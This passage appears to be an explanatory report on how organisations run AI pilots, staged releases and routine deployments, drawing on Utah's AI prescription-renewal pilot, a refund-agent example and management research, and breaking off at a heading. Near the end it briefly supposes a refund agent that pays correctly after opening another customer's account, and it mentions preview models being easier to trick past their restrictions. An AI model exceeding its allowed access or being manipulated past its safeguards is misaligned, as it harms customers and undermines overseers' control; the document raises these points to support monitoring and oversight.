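# Measuring exploratory and routine AI deployments, and deciding when to widen a release

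## What separates a pilot, a staged release and a routine deployment?

Deployment is the step at which an AI system starts doing real work for people, such as answering customers or renewing prescriptions. People use the terms for different kinds of deployment loosely, but in a pilot, an organisation usually tries the system on a small group for a few months to find out whether it works. In a staged release, it usually opens the system to a few users, then to more, and decides at each point whether to carry on. In a routine deployment, it usually runs the system every day as part of normal operations.

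A pilot is real use of a system, limited in scale and time, mainly to answer stated questions. A routine deployment is continuing use, mainly to deliver a service at a known standard. A staged release widens use in steps, each of which depends on a decision to continue, in order to reach wide use while limiting the effect of any one mistake. It can start with a pilot and end in a routine deployment.

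Governments struggled to use these terms consistently long before AI. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, reviewed for the Cabinet Office how British departments ran their pilots. He found "pilots" of policies that ministers had already settled in every detail, while some genuine trials were called "pathfinders" or "trailblazers". One minister recalled having a choice of labels for a single pilot. Jowell wanted departments to keep the word for rigorous early evaluations, done while they could still change the policy, and to declare beforehand whether a pilot was about the policy's effects or the best way to deliver it. He thought a pilot redundant if the policy was already settled. The same test works for software. If no result would make the organisation change or drop the system, the "pilot" is the first stage of a roll-out.

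APM, the British association for project managers, makes a similar distinction. A pilot shows whether an idea is viable before anyone commits substantial resources, while what APM calls a "trial" is used to manage the risk of rolling out a project already under way. Two of Jowell's cases fit this distinction. Earnings Top-Up, a scheme for low-paid workers, ran as a pilot for several years and never went national, although it improved the design of later policies. Sure Start, a programme for young children, was too big to launch everywhere at once, so officials introduced it in phases and learned what they could along the way.

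### Purpose, exposure and maturity

A definition based on purpose doesn't specify how many people a system affects or how finished it is. Other definitions are based on size. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a US federal pilot as a use "in a limited test or pilot capacity". But a small trial can still cause harm, and it may not stay small.

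In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with an AI system. This is a pilot in purpose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each agreement of this kind as a "controlled test" of safety and governance, and Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months. But the stakes are high. The system covers 192 drugs for conditions that include hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the company's founders, reported that it could reach tens of thousands of patients in its first year.

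The pilot limits risk by moving in phases. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and reviews those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. (Fortune instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per medication category, which could be a much larger number.) About three months in, the pilot was still in its first phase and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The drugs were serious and the possible reach was large, but the system could not yet renew a prescription on its own.

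Even a fairly mature scheme can be run as a pilot. Scotland piloted Drug Treatment and Testing Orders, a sentence for people who commit crimes to fund a drug habit, after England and Wales had already tried them and judged them a success. It was a proper pilot because Scotland still needed to find out whether the orders would work in its own courts. With software, people usually confuse maturity with purpose because of the word "beta". It marks a product as unfinished, but a company can offer an unfinished product to millions of people, or run it as an everyday service without trying to answer any particular question.

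### Operating scope: the refund example

Suppose a shop wants an AI system to handle refund requests. In the most cautious setup, the system recommends paying or refusing each request, and an employee decides. With more authority, the system prepares the payment and sends it once an employee approves. With still more, it pays refunds on its own up to a cap, say $50. The shop could use the same model in all three setups.

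*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses refunds to argue that organisations should approve a use at a particular operating scope, rather than "the refund project" as a whole. The scope specifies what the system may do, for whom, at what volume, in what setting and with how much human review. If the system only recommends refunds, a mistake wastes a minute of a clerk's time, provided the clerk notices it. If it pays refunds after a person approves them, catching a mistake depends on whether the approver is still reading carefully late in the afternoon. If it acts alone, a mistake loses money, and a customer who finds wording that works can use it again.

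For this reason, Srivastava's framework does not accept results gathered at lower authority, or under closer human review, as evidence for higher authority or looser review. Evidence can transfer to higher volume or transaction limits if someone states, justifies and evaluates the assumption behind the transfer. The stricter rule for authority and review looks right, because an error rate recorded while clerks check everything reflects the clerks and the system together, not how the system would perform without them.

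In the worked example, the recommender and the version that acts after approval may both run as live pilots, but the approval version cannot pass the risk test at the larger scope its owners want. The autonomous version may run only where its decisions have no effect. The data are synthetic and the thresholds are the author's own prototype policy, so the example illustrates a way of reasoning and is not evidence of how real refund agents perform.

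Overall scores don't show these differences. Srivastava also ran a synthetic case through a public Amazon Web Services sample for ranking AI projects. The sample's code returned a conditional go, but the rule in its documentation gave a no-go. Even if the two had agreed, a manager would not know whether the verdict applied to a system that gives advice or one that makes payments.

### What can widen, and what can be undone

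A release can widen along at least six dimensions, separately or together.

| Dimension | What a wider step looks like | Can the organisation reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | From the developer's own staff (internal deployment) to invited customers, then everyone | Yes, by closing access, though some people will have come to rely on it |
| Capabilities | From refunds to exchanges and store credit | Yes, by switching the function off |
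| Authority to act | From recommending, to acting after approval, to acting alone up to a cap | Yes for future actions; past payments stay paid unless someone recovers them |
| Volume | From a few hundred requests a day to all of them | Yes, by setting a limit, if staff can take back the work |
| Geography | From one country to several | Usually, subject to local contracts and law |
| Access to model weights | From use on the developer's servers to a file anyone can download | No |

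The last row refers to weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum from models that a company keeps private to models whose weights, data and code are freely available to everyone. Towards the closed end is Shevlane's idea of structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. People use the model through a controlled interface, and the developer can monitor them and revoke access. The developer loses that control once it releases the weights. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that developers will in effect be unable to decommission what others build with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that monitoring then falls to distribution platforms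 and the firms that run the model.

Opening a service and publishing weights are separate steps, even when a developer takes them close together. Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The largest GPT-2 weights came out 264 days after the announcement. The Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 weights came out on the day of the announcement, so early public use could not have changed the decision to publish them.

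Reversing a step also doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. The shop can take away the refund system's authority without recovering the money it has already refunded, and stopping a drug doesn't undo the doses a patient has already taken.

Some widening is easy to miss because the user count stays the same. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot, by a company called August AI, in which prescribers at first check refills before they reach the patient and in later phases check them only afterwards. Even if the patients, drugs and software stay the same, this change considerably widens the operating scope. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the health policy scholar Michelle Mello worries about "scope creep", where a vendor substantially changes a tool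 after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that, if the system proves safe, they hope to move from renewals to some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics in low-risk cases.

### The tools for controlling a release

In shadow mode, a system runs on real cases but its outputs have no effect. The refund system records what it would have paid, while staff decide the actual refunds. The shop learns about the system's errors but, as Srivastava notes, sees no realised value.

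A gate is a decision point between stages where the team must show certain evidence before the scope widens. Utah's move from checking renewals beforehand to checking them afterwards is an obvious place for one.

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the organisation halts or reverses a stage. For the shop, the condition might be more than two wrong payments per thousand in any week. A general power to stop is weaker. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lets either the state or the company end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but its termination clause lists no result that would require them to.

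A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a set margin, even if other measures improve. If the shop wants faster refunds, it could use customer satisfaction as a guardrail metric.

Rollback means returning users to the previous version or withdrawing the system. Both require a fallback, and a shop that has let its refund clerks go may no longer have one.

### Harm, evidence and success

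When a manager says "it's only a pilot", they may mean that some extra harm is acceptable, that the team needs less evidence before starting, or that a bad result wouldn't count as failure. How much harm to accept, how much evidence to require and how to define success are separate questions, though people often confuse them.

If the shop tries its system on 300 customers instead of 300,000, it puts far less money at risk in total, but each customer's chance of a wrongful refusal doesn't change. A small trial therefore protects the organisation and society much better than it protects the people in it. It can also make the safeguards look better than they are, because a review team that keeps up at pilot volume may fall behind after expansion, as Srivastava's numerical model of refunds illustrates.

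Evidence about a system's safety can grow while the limit on harm stays fixed. Srivastava's expected-loss check can return "insufficient" as well as pass or fail, for a design that would meet the limit on paper but hasn't yet been shown to meet it in use. Utah's five-month figures are somewhat similar. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Whether 91% is good enough depends on what would have happened to those remaining patients without a physician's review, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. An earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more relevant. At that point, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company's analyses rated disagreements with clinicians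 as minor-to-moderate risk or below. But those ratings came from the company and covered a period when clinicians authorised everything.

Jowell held that a pilot which exposes a flawed policy has succeeded, since it may have averted a larger failure. By contrast, a routine refund service found to be paying the wrong people has failed. The Utah pilot could also be going well as a test even though it hasn't shown that patients are better off. After three months the Office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established.

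A pilot and a routine service can differ in what counts as success, how much evidence is required and how much risk of harm is acceptable. What counts as success is the easiest of the three to vary. The evidence has to vary somewhat, because a team that already had enough for routine use would have little reason to run a pilot, but people disagree about how much should exist before the first real user. They also disagree about whether the harm limit may vary, so that an organisation could ask people in a pilot to bear a risk it would refuse to impose in routine service. Jowell recommended using the small scale of pilots to try ideas that would otherwise be too risky, though he also insisted that organisers address the danger to participants and not rely on informed consent alone. Srivastava's prototype policy allows a "high" residual risk in a pilot, and for expansion it allows less as the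 system's authority increases. Utah's terms are closer to keeping the same harm limit in a pilot. The Office speaks of keeping the safety and quality standards that patients expect, and an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against the company. The state's Medical Licensing Board still asked for the programme to be suspended, at a stage when physicians were reviewing every renewal.

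## What does management research say about judging exploratory and routine work?

Management researchers have argued for decades that an organisation should judge new and established work by different measures of success. They generally say much less about how much harm each may cause. Much of the argument goes back to March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). *Revisiting James March (1991)* (Wilden, Hohberger and Devinney, 2018) describes the large and varied body of research that March's article inspired.

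### Why organisations drift towards what they already do

March used "exploitation" to mean using and refining what an organisation already knows, and "exploration" to mean search, experiment and risk-taking. An organisation needs both, and they compete for the same money and people. If it only explores, it pays for experiments but gains little from them because it never develops its ideas. Relying only on exploitation can leave it stuck with a tolerable method while a better one goes untried.

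March thought organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because the rewards of exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive and often appear far from the people who did the exploring. The shop from the refund example could simplify the form its clerks fill in and count the minutes saved by the end of the week. If it tests an AI system instead, it may wait months for a result, the system may not help, and any savings may appear in another department's budget.

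The drift also reinforces itself, because people get better at whatever they do often, benefit more from it, and so do it more. A company can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a superior one a proper try. Measured results also depend partly on practice. A shop that compares a three-month AI pilot with clerks who have ten years' experience is partly measuring the difference in experience. If it judges both by this quarter's cost per refund, the pilot may well look worse even if it would be the better method in the long run.

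In one of March's computer simulations, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 facts, and their organisation has a "code" of official beliefs about the same facts. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code changes to match the people who are right more often than it is. The organisation's beliefs ended up most accurate when the code changed quickly but people adopted its beliefs slowly. When people adopted them quickly, too few differing views remained to improve the code. This suggests letting teams in a pilot use a new system in different ways for a while before standardising. But nobody in the model checks beliefs against reality, and it contains no data from real firms, so managers can't use it to work out how long to wait.

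### What a failure rate counts

Robert Sutton, a Stanford professor of management science, turned March's distinction into advice for managers in *Weird Ideas That Spark Innovation*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review. He thought the practices that suit one kind of work are wrong for the other. McDonald's does both kinds. It tries to make every Big Mac the same, which is routine work, but it also spent some of its profits on a way to cook fries in 65 seconds instead of 210, which is exploratory.

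In an interview with tompeters.com, he explained the difference in terms of variation. Managers should eliminate variation in routine work, because a drug company wants every dose to be identical. They should encourage it in innovative work, because they need many different ideas and most new ideas are bad. Intel did both. It taught its staff how to argue over ideas, but its motto for building chip plants was "copy exactly", down to the colour of the pipes.

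The same failure rate can mean different things in different kinds of work. Sutton described a research manager at Intel who expected her team to fail about eight times in ten and criticised people who failed less. That rate would be disastrous on a production line. In research, it may mean that people are trying things whose outcome they can't predict, and a very low rate may mean they are only repeating what already works. Sutton's rule for innovation was to reward both success and failure, and to punish inaction (Stanford GSB, 2001). A high failure rate can still be profitable if a few large successes pay for everything else, as they do for some venture capitalists.

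Sutton limited this advice. He would not reward failure or encourage defiance in routine surgery or flying, where people can reliably tell success from failure and there is a right way to do the job. In a 2004 talk, *Two Weird Ideas That Work*, he recommended letting creative staff ignore their superiors, but said that nobody wants a surgical team to ignore the head surgeon.

AI pilots are often both exploratory and routine, because they use new technology for a routine task. Utah's pilot, for example, uses AI to renew prescriptions, which is ordinary medical work. Sutton's eight in ten is the share of projects that come to nothing, whereas a prescribing system's error rate counts errors that affect patients. A company could therefore accept that most of its AI pilots will never lead to a wider release and still hold each one to a strict limit on errors. Sutton's argument gives no reason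 to accept more wrong prescriptions just because the prescriber is new, and his remarks on surgery suggest that we shouldn't.

### Which failures deserve tolerance

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard Business School professor, classified failures by their cause. Edmondson (2011), in *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, described three kinds:

- **Preventable failures** usually happen when someone departs from a known process in routine work, through inattention or lack of skill, for instance.
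- **Complex failures** come from a combination of needs, people and problems that may never have occurred before, as in a hospital emergency room. Small ones are inevitable, so staff have to catch them before several line up.
- **Intelligent failures** come from experiments whose answer nobody could have known beforehand.

A refund pilot could produce all three kinds of failure. If someone sets the payment cap at $500 instead of $50, the failure is preventable. If a new returns policy, a holiday rush and a tired reviewer together let wrong payments through, the failure is complex. If the shop tests the system on 50 requests that mix two languages to find out whether it can read them, and it can't, the failure is intelligent. Calling the whole project exploratory would excuse too much, because only the last failure taught the shop something it couldn't have already known.

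Edmondson calls a failure intelligent only if the experiment was necessary, because the exact situation was new. The experiment should also be thoughtful, produce useful information quickly and be no larger than it needs to be. A shop that experiments on 30,000 customers when it could have learned the same thing from 300 doesn't meet her standard, even if it learns a lot.

The design firm IDEO met these conditions when it began advising clients on strategy. It started with one small project for a mattress company and didn't announce a new business. The client kept its old strategy, so the project failed. IDEO then hired people with MBAs and added some of the client's managers to the team. By the time Edmondson wrote, strategy services brought in over a third of IDEO's revenue.

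Edmondson also wanted pilots to run in representative conditions. A telecommunications company she calls Telco tested high-speed internet in a suburb of educated, technically confident customers, with unusually good service staff. The pilot went extremely well. Telco then launched across a large city, missed 75% of its commitments and built up 12,000 late orders. Edmondson thought a pilot with limited support, less experienced customers and old computers would have been more useful, because the company would have seen what could go wrong. But managers would have designed that pilot only if they expected to be rewarded for finding problems.

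Most managers seem to expect failures to be blamed even when nobody is at fault. Executives whom Edmondson asked usually said that 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, but that 70% to 90% were treated as if they were. These are informal guesses, but the gap is large, and people who expect blame hide mistakes. At Ford, managers coded every part of the business green in their first reports to a new chief executive, although the company had lost several billion dollars the year before. A pilot produces very little evidence if its staff report this way.

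An organisation can tolerate intelligent failure and still be strict about routine work, and it can learn from routine work too. A worker on a Toyota assembly line who spots a problem pulls a cord. If the team can't fix it within a minute, production stops until they understand it. This is a stopping rule for routine work, and Toyota accepts the lost revenue.

### Gates that stop projects, and milestones that test assumptions

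Companies have long used formal reviews to decide whether to continue developing a new product. The best-known system is Stage-Gate. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes it as a series of stages, typically five, with a gate before each. At each gate, managers check the quality of the work and decide whether to fund the next stage or end the project.

In practice, gate meetings rarely stop a project. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, based on a survey of 105 business units, warns that some companies' gates are really just project reviews. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), writing for McKinsey, made the same complaint. Since a gate meeting rarely delays or halts funding, people have little reason to prepare for a real decision. In an article for innovationmanagement.se, Cooper himself objected that too many firms judge a project by whether it is on schedule and within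 budget. A refund pilot could be both and still pay the wrong people.

Edmondson argues that organizations are slow to stop failing projects because of hope, hierarchy and the stigma of failure. Engineers may suspect a fatal flaw months before anyone formally gives up. The drug company Eli Lilly has tried to reduce the stigma since the early 1990s by holding "failure parties" for good experiments that didn't work, which frees its scientists to move on sooner.

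Discovery-driven planning focuses on finding wrong assumptions by having managers write down what they are assuming and then test it. McGrath and MacMillan, who describe the method in *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995), begin with expensive mistakes by capable companies. Disney's European theme park had lost more than $1 billion by 1994, and Federal Express lost $600 million on a fax product called Zapmail. Some of the risk was unavoidable, but McGrath and MacMillan thought companies could prevent many such failures.

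The planner starts with the result that would make the project worthwhile and works backwards. Suppose the refund shop handles 40,000 requests a year, and each takes a clerk six minutes at $25 an hour. The clerks' time costs $100,000 a year. If the AI system costs $20,000 a year to run and the shop wants to save $40,000 overall, the system must replace $60,000 of that time. It would have to handle 60% of requests without a clerk, before counting the cost of wrong payments. The project depends on reaching that 60%, so the shop should test whether the system can do it early, perhaps in shadow mode, before spending money on anything else.

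Clay Christensen, the Harvard innovation scholar, saw this as a reversal of stage-gate planning. In *Innovation Killers* (2008), which McGrath's website excerpts, he pointed out that teams know what numbers will win funding, so they adjust their assumptions until the forecast reaches them. It is more honest to state the required numbers first and then ask what would have to be true to reach them.

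At each milestone, managers should justify the next stage by what they learned in the previous one, according to *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* (2009), a review of McGrath and MacMillan's later book. *Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (2008), a teaching note that McGrath and MacMillan wrote with a colleague, defines success as the most useful learning for the least expenditure. By this definition, a shop that spends $5,000 to discover that the system can handle only 20% of requests has run a successful pilot. The value of sample information is one way to quantify that learning.

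Rice, O'Connor and Pierantozzi (2008), in *Learning Plan to Counter Project Uncertainty*, thought Stage-Gate worked well for fairly predictable projects where the main doubt was technical performance, and discovery-driven planning worked well for projects with somewhat more uncertainty. An AI system can move between these groups as an organisation learns about it.

*New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, a more recent proposal from PDMA, an association of product managers, argues that gates should be redesigned for fast learning, since AI now lets firms prototype and test in days. That makes sense for a prototype that no customer uses, but it is less convincing when the gate protects patients, because faster software development doesn't make a drug's side effects appear sooner.

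### What evidence-based management asks of a pilot

Evidence-based management means basing decisions on the best available evidence instead of habit, fashion or what a competitor is doing. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued for it in the mid-2000s, as did Denise Rousseau, all taking medicine as a model. It suits both exploratory and routine deployments, but is harder to apply to a pilot because the organisation has little experience of its own to rely on.

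A manager running the refund pilot would first look for what others have already found. She would write down what she expects the system to do and which results would change her plans. She would also need a comparison, such as requests that clerks handled during the same weeks, because refunds in January may differ greatly from refunds in June. She would have to act on the result even if she had promised her boss a success.

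Most of the advice above has not met this standard. March relied on theory and simulations. Edmondson drew on two decades of studying companies and hospitals, but her argument about pilots relies mainly on cases such as Telco and IDEO. Sutton said that research supported his ideas, but in the interview he mostly illustrated them with companies he knew. The case for discovery-driven planning also relies on examples, and the complaint that gates rarely stop projects comes from a survey and from consultants' experience. Cases like these can show that a problem exists, but not how much better a company would do if it followed the advice.

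### Do people who test their ideas do better?

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials with entrepreneurs. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Most of the firms were young, but the London trial also included more established small firms.

In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two training programmes. Both groups had the same instructors and number of sessions, and learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests (which show different versions of something to different groups and compare the results). Only the treatment group learned to state a theory of why the business should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their beliefs. One London participant believed customers cared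 about solving a problem, not about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than cards he advertised as ordinary products.

Research assistants then phoned the entrepreneurs about every four weeks, for up to 16 months (nine in London). The table shows the training's effect on a firm's chance of ending its project and on its revenue. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the training had made no difference.

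| Trial | Firms | Chance of ending the project | Revenue over the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.647) | +€10,799 (p = 0.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.044) | +€1,517 (p = 0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.084) | +€3,254 (p = 0.027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.035) | +€12,228 (p = 0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.030) |

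The result on stopping is fairly solid, since all four estimates are in the same direction and trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier. This matters for pilots because the stage-gate literature suggests that organisations find stopping hard. Teaching people to say in advance what they expect, and why, seems to make stopping easier.

The revenue result is weaker. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, and revenue ranged from zero to almost €1.5 million, so a few firms could strongly influence the average.

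The 2016 trial found that trained founders made more radical changes to their product or target customers, but the later trials didn't confirm this, which is a reason to be cautious about small studies. In the combined data, training made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think trained founders searched in a more focused way.

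They treat stopping as a good outcome because it saves money and effort that a poor idea would have wasted. That's plausible, and the higher revenue is consistent with it, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned, and some founders may have given up on good ideas. The people trained in the trials had also volunteered for a course. A large company that sends its managers on the same course may not get the same result, particularly if their bosses still punish failure.

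Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, studied many more companies but couldn't assign them at random. They followed 35,918 technology start-ups for 173 weeks between 2015 and 2018. Their databases recorded when each website installed A/B testing software and estimated its weekly page views. About 17% of the start-ups used such software at some point.

Companies that used testing had 280% more page views than those that didn't, but most of that difference had little to do with testing. When the researchers compared each company with itself before and after adoption, the estimate fell to 46%. It fell to about 12% when they also allowed for other technology the company was installing, and to 8.5% when they allowed for each company's existing growth rate. They concluded that the effect was roughly 10% and took about a year to appear. Comparing firms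 that run AI pilots with firms that don't could overstate the effect of pilots in the same way, since firms that run them are more likely to do other things well too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The abstract of the published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports an improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use, far more than the working paper's estimate. Neither estimate comes from a trial, so another change around the time of adoption, such as a new head of product, could account for some of the gain. Page views are also only a rough measure of how a business is doing.

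Koning and colleagues also found that after adopting the software, companies were more likely to have weeks with over 100,000 page views, and also more likely to have weeks with none. Older start-ups gained more traffic, while younger ones became more likely to lose all of theirs. The researchers interpret the younger start-ups' losses as failing faster, because testing can show a founder that nothing is working. But page views can't show whether those companies had bad ideas or gave up on good ones too early.

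## Which measures suit a pilot, and which suit routine use?

An organisation can't choose its safety measures until it has decided how much harm it will allow. People disagree about whether that limit should differ between a pilot and routine use. Some would loosen it for pilots, because a pilot affects few people. Others would keep the same limit for every person and change only the evidence they require and what counts as success. Still others would make the limit stricter for pilots, because nobody knows much about the system yet.

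### The case for looser limits

The argument for looser limits in a pilot is that it handles fewer cases, so its errors do less total damage. A system that handles a hundredth of the cases can make ten times as many mistakes per case and still do less damage overall. Srivastava gives an example with invented figures: 1% of refunds are improper, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000, so the pilot needs no safeguard. At 1,644 cases a day, the expected annual loss is about $1.2 million, and the company would have to stop 75% of the improper payments.

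Extra reliability also costs money, and a company may not want to spend much on a product it could drop next month. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that gains only $900 by raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. When Google acquired YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for YouTube than for its business products, because YouTube was changing quickly and new features mattered more.

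This is a good argument about money and downtime, because a company can add up its own losses and a viewer can try the video again later. It is a poor argument about injuries, because a small pilot doesn't make each patient in it any safer.

### How GitLab separates its stages

GitLab, which makes software for storing, testing and releasing code, publishes its rules for unfinished features. An older version of those rules, *Support for Experiment, Beta, and Generally Available features*, took the looser view and described experiments as a place where "we are allowed to make mistakes", since only people who had opted in would see them.

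GitLab's current rules, *Support for features in different stages of development*, define four stages. An experimental feature may be unstable, lose data or disappear, and GitLab doesn't support it or apply its usual deadlines for fixing security flaws. A beta feature should carry a low risk of data loss and be nearly complete for the user, though GitLab still waives the deadlines. A feature in limited availability is ready for real work at a reduced scale, and one in general availability is ready at any scale. GitLab has to complete a security review before general availability, and the deadlines then apply.

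GitLab also has a useful test for promoting a feature. Staff imagine that the feature has reached the next stage and a known risk has come true. If they would declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready for general release. By the same test, if the refund shop's pilot sometimes pays a refund twice, and the shop would treat that as an emergency in routine service, it should fix the fault before widening the release. GitLab's executives can approve exceptions, so a feature that fails the test may still be released.

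Some of GitLab's rules are closer to keeping the same limit at every stage of release. Experimental and beta features must be off by default. Users can choose to accept extra risk for themselves, but where many customers share a system, one customer's decision to try a feature must not create a risk for the others. Features in limited availability must meet the same security requirements as those in general availability, although fewer people may use them.

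Many AI pilots can't rely on consent in this way. The shop chooses to try the refund system, but the customer whose refund it wrongly refuses does not. Even at GitLab, an administrator can switch on a feature for a whole group, so some people may be using it without having chosen to.

### The case for the same limit, or a stricter one

The argument for keeping the same limit is that an injury is just as bad in a pilot as in routine service. An organisation can't prove at the start that an untested system meets the limit, but it can add enough human review to meet it anyway. Utah did roughly this by having clinicians authorise every renewal in the first phase of its prescribing pilot.

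Microsoft takes a similar approach to preview AI models on Azure, its cloud platform. Its terms, last updated in November 2026, warn that these models may be more likely to produce harmful content and easier to trick into ignoring their restrictions. Customers must still follow the usual acceptable use rules, so they have to add any extra safeguards themselves. This approach depends on customers knowing how to make up for the models' weaknesses.

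Microsoft is stricter about its early access previews. Customers may only test them internally, and may not use them in live operations or to process personal data. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) similarly banned commercial or production use, and sharing the output with outsiders, unless Google gave written permission.

Aviation has taken the stricter approach for much longer. The US rule in eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also bars carrying paying passengers in an aircraft with an experimental certificate. Drug trials similarly start with small groups under close watch. In contrast, a US exemption loosens requirements for federal AI pilot programs.

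These policies strictly limit who could be harmed, but they don't require a better product. Google Cloud excludes its test products from the "Audited Services" in its data-processing terms, so customers get less assurance about them. Customers also have less freedom to use test products that involve generative AI.

Strict limits can make a pilot less informative. An aircraft handles much the same over the sea as over a city, so testers lose little information by flying it over water. But if only the shop's own staff try a refund system, the pilot won't show how it handles angry customers, fraudsters or people who write in two languages. Edmondson's Telco failed partly because its pilot customers were too easy to serve.

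The best default is probably for a pilot to keep the same limit on harm to each person as routine use, but start with a narrower scope. The shop could use real customers' requests from the first day, with a clerk approving every decision and each payment capped at $50. It could accept slow replies, missing features and wasted payments, because these mainly affect the shop or people who can easily go elsewhere.

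### What to measure

A pilot's measures should show how quickly the organisation is learning and whether it can catch mistakes, while measures for routine use should show whether the service is still doing its job properly. The table lists the main measures and how people can game them.

| Measure | Mainly for | What it shows | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per $10,000 | Pilot | How cheaply the team is learning | Ask easy questions whose answers won't change anything |
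| New failure types per week | Pilot | Whether there is still a lot to discover | Count one fault as several, or stop looking for new ones |
| Reviewer overrides | Pilot | How often a person had to correct the system | Rush reviewers so that they approve more |
| Near misses | Pilot | How often someone caught an error just before it did harm | Discourage people from reporting them |
| Time to detect | Pilot | How long an error goes unnoticed | Start the clock at the first complaint |
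| Time to roll back | Pilot | How quickly the organisation can return to the old process | Time only a rehearsed drill on a quiet day |
| Error and incident rates against the previous process | Routine use | Whether the system does better than what it replaced | Compare it with a bad month, or give it easier cases |
| Drift | Routine use | Whether the cases or the results are changing over time | Reset the starting point every quarter |
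| Differences between groups | Routine use | Who suffers most of the errors | Use groups so broad that the differences disappear |
| Cost per correct outcome | Routine use | Whether the service is worth its full cost | Leave out review time and the cost of fixing mistakes |
| Error budget remaining | Routine use | Whether the service can afford risky changes | Lower the target, or relabel errors |

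Most of these measures are useful at both stages. A pilot can't support a wider release without some estimate of the error rate, and the team running a routine service still needs to know how fast it can roll back.

### Reading a pilot's measures

The team should count a question only if the answer could change what the shop does. For example, "Can it handle 60% of requests without a clerk?" counts, but "Do customers like it?" doesn't if the shop will continue either way.

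To find new types of failure, someone has to look at what the system did as well as what it produced. This is especially true of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a payments database. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends recording every step and having experts review a sample. One project it describes found 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 records from systems that combine several agents.

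A falling count of new problem types may mean that the shop has found most of them, or that reviewers were busy and checked fewer cases. Reporting new types per hundred cases reviewed is therefore safer. The count also depends on what reviewers check for. According to Huo and colleagues, only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover areas such as security, performance and privacy. A team with similar habits could go weeks without finding a new security flaw because it rarely checks for one.

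Overrides are also ambiguous. If clerks change 9% of the system's decisions in March and 3% in May, the system may have improved or the clerks may have stopped reading carefully. The shop can check whether they still are by mixing made-up bad requests in with the real ones. By Srivastava's calculation, if clerks catch all 29 of these, the shop can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. To show that they catch at least 95%, they need to catch 59 out of 59. This test doesn't measure how common such errors are in real requests, or how well clerks catch kinds of error that the shop didn't think to include.

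The number of reported near misses is hard to interpret because it often rises when staff become more willing to report them. The share that led to a fix is a better measure.

With agents, time to detect should be counted from the mistake itself. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50, when many later decisions depend on it. Software teams already measure recovery. Google explains that the research group DORA uses four measures of software delivery, including the time a team takes to restore service and the share of its changes that fail. The shop should also record how much money went out before it stopped the system.

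An agent can reach a correct result through a bad process. If a refund agent pays the right amount after opening another customer's account, a measure of correct refunds would count the case as a success. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends also tracking how often an agent breaks its constraints and how complete the record of its actions is. Agents can also give different answers to the same request, so a team should run important tests many times and look at the spread of results.

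### Reading routine measures

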